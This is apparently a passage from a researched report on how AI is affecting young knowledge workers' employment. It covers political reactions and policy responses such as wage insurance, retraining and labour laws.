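Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3 percent lower than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. For workers of all ages, employment in these jobs grew by 0.1 percent.

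### How much of the gap AI caused

In one test, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for other differences between them and using firms with records back to 2018. They do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

| Adjusted for | Growth gap, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
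| Working from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half. After all three adjustments, the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Education may matter because occupations that employ many graduates had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

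Timing is the other difficulty, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment in exposed and less exposed occupations was already diverging at times before November 2022, especially during the pandemic. They respond in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by then, so the later fall did more than undo a temporary gain. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But the Stanford lab notes that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes earlier declines mainly to other causes.

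Some studies find no effect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work suggesting that a weaker economy, rather than technology, reduced demand for exposed workers. It also cites a 2025 study by Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll research, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's household survey.

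These results conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the payroll sample in 2022, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 percent fall in employment among those exposed young workers lowers total employment by less than half a percent, which would be hard to detect in a study of the whole workforce. Still, the gap among young workers is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which over-represent large firms and exposed occupations. AI probably explains some of the gap since 2024, but 19 percent is best taken as a high estimate of its effect.

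### Layoffs and pay

Payroll records show no wave of layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that since 2022 people of all ages have left or lost their jobs less often and employers have hired less, a combination known as "low hire, low fire". But they cite a 2026 study that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI in California.

American unemployment was still low in February 2026, according to the Burning Glass Institute. That suits people who want to keep the job they have, but graduates have a harder time. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that graduates in computer science and related subjects face conditions as tough as in a major recession. They have fared worse than the young lawyers Turchin expected to turn revolutionary, most of whom were still finding work as lawyers.

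Base pay in occupations exposed to AI has not fallen behind pay elsewhere. Employers have cut hiring instead, perhaps because pay cuts anger the people they want to keep. The data exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a programmer's income. They also miss graduates who trained as programmers but took warehouse jobs, because their pay counts under warehouse work.

Freelancers, who have no salary, saw their income change sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, within four months of ChatGPT's release, writing jobs fell by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24 percent.

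### Students and recent graduates

People who have not finished training can still change course, but they have less to go on than the schoolgirls who saw telephone exchanges switching to dial while offices were hiring typists. A student choosing a subject in 2026 has to guess which work AI will be doing in 2030.

First-year students can change subject with little loss, but recent and soon-to-be graduates have already spent years learning the skill, and the payroll data show that they are the ones struggling to get hired.

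### Who could find other work

Losing a job does lasting damage to some people and little to others. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, tried to estimate who would cope best if AI did start to cost many people their jobs. They scored 356 occupations, covering 96 percent of American workers, on four things:

- the savings that workers could draw on quickly
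- how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones
- whether they live in areas with many jobs
- how few of them are 55 or older

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that the workers most exposed to AI are generally better placed than others to adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in jobs with an above-average capacity to adapt, including software developers, financial managers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptability. Most of them do clerical work, and 86 percent are women. They include 2.5 million office clerks and 1.7 million secretaries, so the occupations that computers have been shrinking since the 1980s are again the most vulnerable.

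The scores are estimates based on research into how people fared after past layoffs, and that research is less reassuring about professionals than the total scores suggest. Savings don't necessarily lead to a better job. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found that severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer without noticeably raising their next wage. Another found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent of their wages, compared with 3 percent for those who had not finished high school, though a Swedish study found smaller losses among the better educated.

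Workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never fully did. People from prestigious occupations may also be more prone to depression after losing their jobs. Manning and colleagues' index leaves out the loss of meaning and identity, so it does not measure the status loss that seems to matter to voters.

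The index also describes people who already have jobs, while the evidence so far shows harm to people looking for one. It counts an older workforce as a disadvantage, which is reasonable for layoffs, but the measured losses fall on workers aged 22 to 25, who have had little time to save. Manning and Aguirre cite research showing that people who graduate in a recession can earn less for years afterwards, and the same may happen to computer science graduates if AI has created a similar job market for them.

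### Whether AI closes the escape routes

Displaced groups in the past usually found work that the change had not affected or had created more of. Scribes could keep accounts and write letters, samurai staffed ministries and schools, and young women who would have been telephone operators became typists or waitresses. Each invention took over one kind of work. AI can write letters, keep accounts, type, proofread and teach much of what a schoolmaster taught, though it affects waitressing less.

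Suppose, with invented numbers, that a displaced worker can apply for jobs in five related occupations and has a 30 percent chance of finding one in each within a year. Her chance of finding at least one job is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If a machine closes one of the five occupations, her chance falls only to 76 percent. If AI closes four, it falls to 30 percent. Even that is too high, because other workers from the closed occupations will be applying for the same jobs.

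Manning and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their evidence comes mainly from local layoffs, after which related occupations were still hiring. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of available jobs may matter more than a worker's savings or skills. Their measure of transferable skills also relies on government projections of which occupations will grow by 2034, so if those projections underestimate AI's effects, some of the job moves it counts as possible will not be. AI is also spreading much faster than dial telephones, which AT&T took almost sixty years to install everywhere.

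Payroll data give an early indication of how many of the lost jobs are being replaced by other work. In November 2022, about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. Falling employment in those groups reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, and growth in less exposed groups added back about 4. Other jobs therefore replaced roughly two-thirds of those lost, compared with nearly all when towns changed to dial telephones. The comparison is rough because the payroll data cover only firms that already existed, and hiring has been weak for other reasons too.

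The replacement jobs may also be worse. Employment of home health aides, whose work AI barely affects, has grown faster among the youngest workers than in any other age group. For someone who trained as a programmer, becoming an aide would mean a large drop in pay and rank, and their earnings probably would not recover.

Closed routes may reopen, since new technology also creates new tasks and can increase demand by making things cheaper. The growth in freelance machine-learning work is a small example. Earlier economies absorbed displaced typists and bookkeepers this way. Whether this will work again depends mainly on whether people remain better than AI at the new tasks, which nobody can yet measure.

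Forecasters expect many job openings, but mostly in work that displaced professionals could not start right away. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that about 11 million Americans (with a range of 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupation in the next decade. It projects that more jobs will be created than lost, with much of the growth in health care, construction and management. But only about one in seven of the people who have to move could do so with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. *Metro areas face shortages in middle-skills workforce* (Community College Daily, 2026) reports a similar forecast from Georgetown University that all 55 of the largest American metropolitan areas will run short of qualified workers for certain occupations.

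These forecasts depend on how fast employers adopt AI, which is why McKinsey's high figure is almost three times its low one. If the forecasts are roughly right, a displaced analyst could become a nurse or an electrician, but only after paying for a second qualification, possibly while still repaying the loan for the first.

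## How knowledge workers and governments are responding to AI

Most Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, but professionals whose work AI can do disagree about whether they will gain or lose. A few groups have won limits on AI through union contracts, licensing laws and lawsuits. No mass movement of displaced professionals is known to have formed by December 2026, though several commentators expect one. Governments have regulated some uses of AI at work but have offered little money to people who lose work to it.

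### What exposed workers think

In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. The poll covered adults in general, so it can't show what programmers or lawyers think.

Well-paid workers are more hopeful about AI than others. Semafor reports that in a poll for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to improve their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000. High earners do much of the work that AI can now do, but many of them seem to expect to use it rather than lose out to it. Unlike the samurai, who could read in an 1876 decree what they were about to lose, a lawyer in 2026 can reasonably hope that AI will replace someone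 else.

British workers are more pessimistic. *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) reports a representative survey in which 24 percent expected AI to harm them at work and 10 percent expected to gain. The two groups supported redistribution about equally but differed over immigration and over spending on education and training.

Telling people about the risk of automation may change their political views more than their plans to retrain, though the evidence is mixed. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Golin and Rauh in which information about automation raised support for redistribution but had little effect on intentions to retrain. It also cites a 2023 study in which workers did change their training plans.

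Findings on party choice conflict. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds more support for the radical right in AI-exposed occupations across 26 European countries, while July 2026 research on western Europe finds that exposed workers lean towards the mainstream right and against redistribution. The 26-country data come from surveys between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT, so respondents can hardly have been reacting to chatbots. The result may instead reflect what sort of people held these jobs.

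Money may not be workers' main political grievance about AI. For *What is Work For?* (2026), Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where he also works, supported the study. The 26 percent who worked mainly for pay were the most supportive of redistribution and of dismantling political institutions. But the link between expecting AI to damage jobs in one's industry and believing that politics is "rigged" was strongest among those who mainly valued purpose, companionship or status. Jacobs can't tell whether fear of AI causes this pessimism or pessimists are more afraid of AI.

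Researchers have not yet published anything on displaced professionals comparable to Kurer's work on European clerks. Current surveys mostly record what people expect to happen to them.

### Contracts, licences and lawsuits

The clearest victories have gone to workers who could stop production. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or from reducing a writer's credit because of an AI draft. In January 2025, 45,000 dockworkers won a contract that requires union approval before ports buy automated equipment, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Grievance Economy* (2026).

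Some office workers have done the same on a smaller scale. The news company Politico's contract with its journalists required 60 days' notice and bargaining before it introduced AI tools that would affect their work, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken it. But only about 1 percent of American workers in finance and in professional and technical services belong to a union. Contracts also protect people who already have jobs, while employers have so far mainly cut hiring of newcomers, who have no work to withhold.

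The law also protects licensed professions by reserving some work for them. Illinois extended this protection in August 2025 by barring AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for administration. It also required community colleges to keep human instructors in charge of their courses. These laws resemble the list of reserved titles that Genoa's scribes asked for in 1472, but legislators justified them on grounds of patient safety and teaching quality. A licence protects the profession more than its junior members, since a lawyer must sign the brief and answer for its mistakes but doesn't have to hire an associate to draft it.

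Programmers, analysts, marketers and writers have no such licence. Writers have turned to copyright law instead. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission from the author. The settlement therefore paid authors for past copying but gave them no way to keep AI out of their trade.

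Street protest has been small. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) lists hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and strikes in the creative industries, but concludes that current protests are not large enough to halt the spread of AI.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Anger about AI helped Democrats win control of Congress in November 2026, but most of that anger concerned data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to these buildings shaped key races, while well-funded political groups that favour rapid AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most Republicans also opposed a new one nearby, yet still voted overwhelmingly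 for Republican candidates.

AI mattered less to U.S. voters in the 2026 midterms than the cost of living. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that in an October poll, 35 percent of adults named AI among the issues most important to their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy.

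Voters can see a data centre, find out who approved it, and may blame it for higher electricity bills, but a graduate who never gets an interview can't easily tell whether to blame software, interest rates or bad luck. This fits the earlier finding that clerks and factory workers seldom blamed machines for their decline.

The reported results don't separate people in AI-exposed jobs from other voters, so they can't show whether programmers or lawyers voted differently because of AI. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In Labow's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

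### Forecasts of a white-collar revolt

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, expects the next American political shock to come from the suburbs. He argues this in the Financial Times article *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'*, using his research centre's index of 784 occupations. The centre estimates that AI puts 9.3 million jobs and $757 billion of annual income at risk within five years, or 19.5 million jobs and $1.5 trillion if companies adopt AI faster.

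The "wired belts" are regions that depend on data, content and other mental work, including the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta and Phoenix. Chakravorti thinks factory workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade suffered from being invisible, but displaced professionals can write and analyse data and already have networks. He told Angelo (2026), in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt*, that these professionals "know their congressman's phone number."

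The electoral part of the argument is plausible. Seven swing states contain about 1.55 million of the jobs at risk, a sixth of the total and an average of 220,000 per state. Donald Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by roughly 29,000 votes, so 15,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result. A small minority of worried professionals could therefore decide a close election without a revolt.

The job forecasts are much less certain. Chakravorti's index projects that AI will displace 55 percent of computer programmers and 57 percent of writers, but payroll records so far show nothing on that scale. The income estimates also vary. Angelo gives $200 billion for the 9.3 million jobs, or about $21,500 each, while Chakravorti's own figure is $757 billion, or about $81,000 each, which is more likely for professional work.

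In The Royal Gazette's *AI waging war on white-collar jobs*, Bloomberg columnist Adrian Wooldridge calls an alienated educated elite "social dynamite" and cites Samuel Huntington's rule that the more educated the unemployed are, the more extreme their destabilizing behaviour. His examples include the French and Russian revolutions, the Nazi Party and the Arab Spring. He chose only cases that ended in upheaval, so the selection problem applies here too. He also grants that modern Western countries have much deeper defences against disorder than France had in the 1780s or Germany in the 1930s.

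An essay in UnHerd (2026) predicts a more drastic political shock over the next decade than any living American has seen, but considers revolution unlikely. It argues that journalists, lawyers and policy staff help make a political system look legitimate, so their loss of faith would spread quickly and probably break up old coalitions before new ones can form. The essay also correctly predicted heavy Republican losses in the midterms, though it based this partly on tariffs and rising costs.

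A Small Wars Journal article warns of radicalization, but its main foreign example, China, suggests withdrawal instead. From 2021, some young Chinese responded to poor prospects by "lying flat", or refusing to compete for careers. Youth unemployment there reached 21.3 percent in 2023 without an uprising. But China's government suppresses dissent, so young people may be angrier than they appear.

### The case for calm

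Displaced professionals in rich countries have more to lose than most rebels of the past. The median member of China's Revolutionary Alliance was 24, while the median American is about 39. Most of the civil wars that Collier and Hoeffler studied began in countries with incomes less than a twentieth of America's today. Many professionals exposed to AI also have savings, a house or a pension, and their skills qualify them for other work.

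Knowledge workers can also vote. Chinese examination candidates had no national elections in 1905, and Japan's samurai had none until 1890. An American angry about AI could vote against the governing party in November 2026 without risking his job, and that party lost. Elections relieve discontent less well when voters trust neither side on the issue, and 39 percent of Americans say they trust neither side on AI.

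Displaced knowledge workers would also struggle to agree on what to demand. Authors want payment for their books, programmers want jobs, and licensed lawyers may want only to keep others out of their field. Many professionals expect to gain from AI. Some own shares in AI companies, and they may all pay less for a will or a tax return. The samurai rebels of the 1870s had much more in common and still fought the government one domain at a time.

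These arguments apply best to people in mid-career. Most 23-year-old graduates with student loans have no savings or pensions to protect, and they are the ones employers have stopped hiring. But they are a small part of the workforce.

Trust in government could also decline without a revolt. Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026) describes research by a German and Austrian team linking the belief that AI will replace jobs to weaker confidence in democracy.

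### Do governments still need these people?

Past elites did well when rulers needed their cooperation. The Meiji government employed samurai because it had few other administrators, and the Ottoman sultans valued the scholars who made their rule acceptable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on citizens in general.

They distinguish explicit and implicit ways in which people keep a state responsive. People do so explicitly by voting, and implicitly because the state needs them to pay its taxes, staff its offices and fill its army and police. Even a dictator has to avoid angering the soldiers who protect him, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems earned most of the income, ran the offices and did the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. It could also predict protests and stop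 them early, which would remove revolt as a last resort.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxpayers. A government could move in that direction even as its revenue grows, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages are 60, profits are 40, and the government taxes wages at 25 percent and profits at 15 percent. It collects 21, 71 percent of it from wages. If AI halves wages to 30 and triples profits to 120, the government collects 25.5, only 29 percent of it from wages.

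If AI halved wages but total income did not grow, profits would rise to only 70 and the government would collect 18, giving it a strong reason to protect wages. This matters in the near future because individual income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of American federal revenue, and the highest-earning 10% of taxpayers pay about 70% of the income tax. Losing the taxes that well-paid professionals pay would hurt the budget long before taxes on AI companies could replace them.

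Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat society as passive. He expects people to react to what they think is coming, not only to what has already happened, and to organize while they still have influence. Displaced workers are now often skilled professionals, he adds, and may organize better than workers whom machines displaced in the past. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to form a bloc that defends the technology, so professionals could end up on both sides.

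The two arguments are partly about different periods. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that has already automated much of its work, while Jedlička describes the conflict during the transition. Both could be right, in which case citizens have more influence now than they will later.

The comparison with oil states is also open to doubt. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it was one already. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. But oil states still needed human soldiers and officials, so their history can't settle what would happen in a state that didn't need them.

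Professionals may lose this kind of influence sooner than other workers. AI can already draft regulations and analyse budgets, but governments still need people to patrol streets and nurse patients. A strike by junior analysts would therefore worry ministers much less than a police strike.

### Paying people who lose work

Severance pay is the simplest compensation, but American federal law doesn't require it. It also seems to give workers more time to search for a job without helping them find a better-paid one.

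Wage insurance pays people who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. The United States offered it to workers aged 50 and over through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. The scheme paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid less than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, when eligibility for the insurance began. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a sudden difference at 50 probably came from the insurance. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years. They also earned about $18,000 more in total over four years, mainly because they returned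 to work sooner. The paper calculates that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

An earlier Canadian experiment had weaker results. The Earnings Supplement Project in the 1990s chose displaced workers at random and offered them 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer raised the share who found such work in time by only about 4 percentage points.

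The American wage insurance rules would do little for professionals. A programmer who went from $130,000 to $80,000 would receive nothing, because her new salary is above the income limit. If the government removed that limit but kept the $10,000 maximum, she would recover a tenth of the $100,000 she loses over two years. Covering half of her loss would cost $50,000. A graduate who never got a first job would have no previous wage to insure.

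The total cost would be large but not impossible to cover. Replacing half of the $757 billion that Chakravorti considers at risk would take about $380 billion a year, or roughly 7 percent of federal revenue, before counting the lost taxes. Samurai stipends took a far larger share of the Meiji government's revenue.

### Retraining

Retraining has a mixed record, and the programmes with the best results differ from those most displaced professionals would need. The main American evaluations are by Peter Schochet and colleagues (2012), Benjamin Hyman (2018), Kenneth Fortson and colleagues (2017), and Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022).

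| Study and programme | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schochet and colleagues, Trade Adjustment Assistance | Similar workers who claimed unemployment benefits | Participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year |
| Hyman, Trade Adjustment Assistance | Workers whose cases went to stricter or more lenient officials | About $50,000 more in total over ten years, but the yearly gain had faded by the end |
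| Fortson and colleagues, general federal job training | Random assignment in 28 areas | The offer of training money had raised earnings little or not at all after 30 months |
| Katz and colleagues, training for particular industries | Random assignment in several programmes | Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent |

The two studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance disagree partly because workers lose income while they train, so four years may be too short to judge the programme. Hyman's method also better separates the programme's effect from differences between the people who enter it. Some officials approved cases more readily than others, so workers in similar situations were approved or refused more or less by luck.

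The industry programmes succeeded by screening applicants, teaching skills that local employers had asked for and helping people into jobs. They served low-paid workers, whose earnings had more room to rise than a lawyer's. Some programmes trained people for computer support and back-office finance, which AI can now partly do. Retraining works only if the new occupation lasts, which training can't guarantee.

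### Public jobs and shares in AI profits

A government can also employ people directly, as Japan's did with the samurai. In a 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber found that public job schemes did little to help people into ordinary work afterwards. But a public job may be worth having for its own sake. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner studied a scheme in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl that guaranteed work to the long-term unemployed, with the order in which people started decided at random. The 62 participants gained income and security, and felt they had more status and purpose. Few other remedies have evidence of restoring some standing as well as money, though nobody knows whether a former analyst would feel the same about a public job.

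Other proposals would tax AI companies' profits and share out the money. Alaska offers a partial precedent. Since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is far too little to replace a salary. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time.

Even an income that matched their full salary might not replace everything people get from work. Jacobs asked workers how much of their salary they would need as a guaranteed income to leave their jobs. Most would leave for their full salary, but 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent. People who worked mainly for status asked for the least, typically 60 percent, and 55 percent of them planned to look for another job or start a business. They seem willing to give up a particular post as long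 as they can compete for another. An income from AI profits would suit them only if there were still positions to compete for.

### Proposals and laws

In a 2024 report for the Brookings Institution, Molly Kinder and colleagues estimated that generative AI could disrupt at least half the tasks of more than 30 percent of American workers. They pointed out that the most exposed industries are among the least unionized, and called for giving workers a say in how employers design and introduce AI. Having a say would help workers influence the change before they lose their jobs, while wage insurance and retraining help only afterwards.

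Chakravorti suggests wage insurance, a requirement that companies disclose AI's effects on their workforce, and modest levies on productivity gains from AI to fund accounts for displaced workers. He would also tie public investment in AI to money for retraining. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have introduced a bill that would require employers to report AI-related layoffs.

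Parliaments rarely discuss compensating workers for the effects of AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used AI to classify 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Less than 1 percent concerned AI and work. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were to support and invest in AI, 21.8 percent to regulate or restrict it, 20.6 percent to train workers, and 2.3 percent to compensate them.

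The radical left most often called for restrictions. Radical-right parties mostly sided with the mainstream right in promoting AI, although some of their votes have come from routine workers threatened by earlier automation. A professional who wants compensation for lost work therefore has few parties to choose from. The speeches date from a period when few people had lost jobs, so this may change if many more do.

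Some governments have addressed layoffs and dismissals linked to AI. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notices of large layoffs whether AI or automation is a reason, though none said yes in the first few months. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that replacing a man with AI was not in itself a lawful reason to dismiss him. The European Union's AI Act classes systems used to hire or manage workers as high-risk, but it doesn't stop employers from replacing people. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2025 bill that would have restricted the use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers.

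Most programs that pay displaced workers predate the AI boom. US Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress failed to renew it. Sweden has one of the schemes best suited to professionals. Since late 2022, it has offered mid-career workers up to 80 percent of their pay, subject to a ceiling, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. Applicants must have worked for at least eight of the previous fourteen years, so recent graduates do not qualify.
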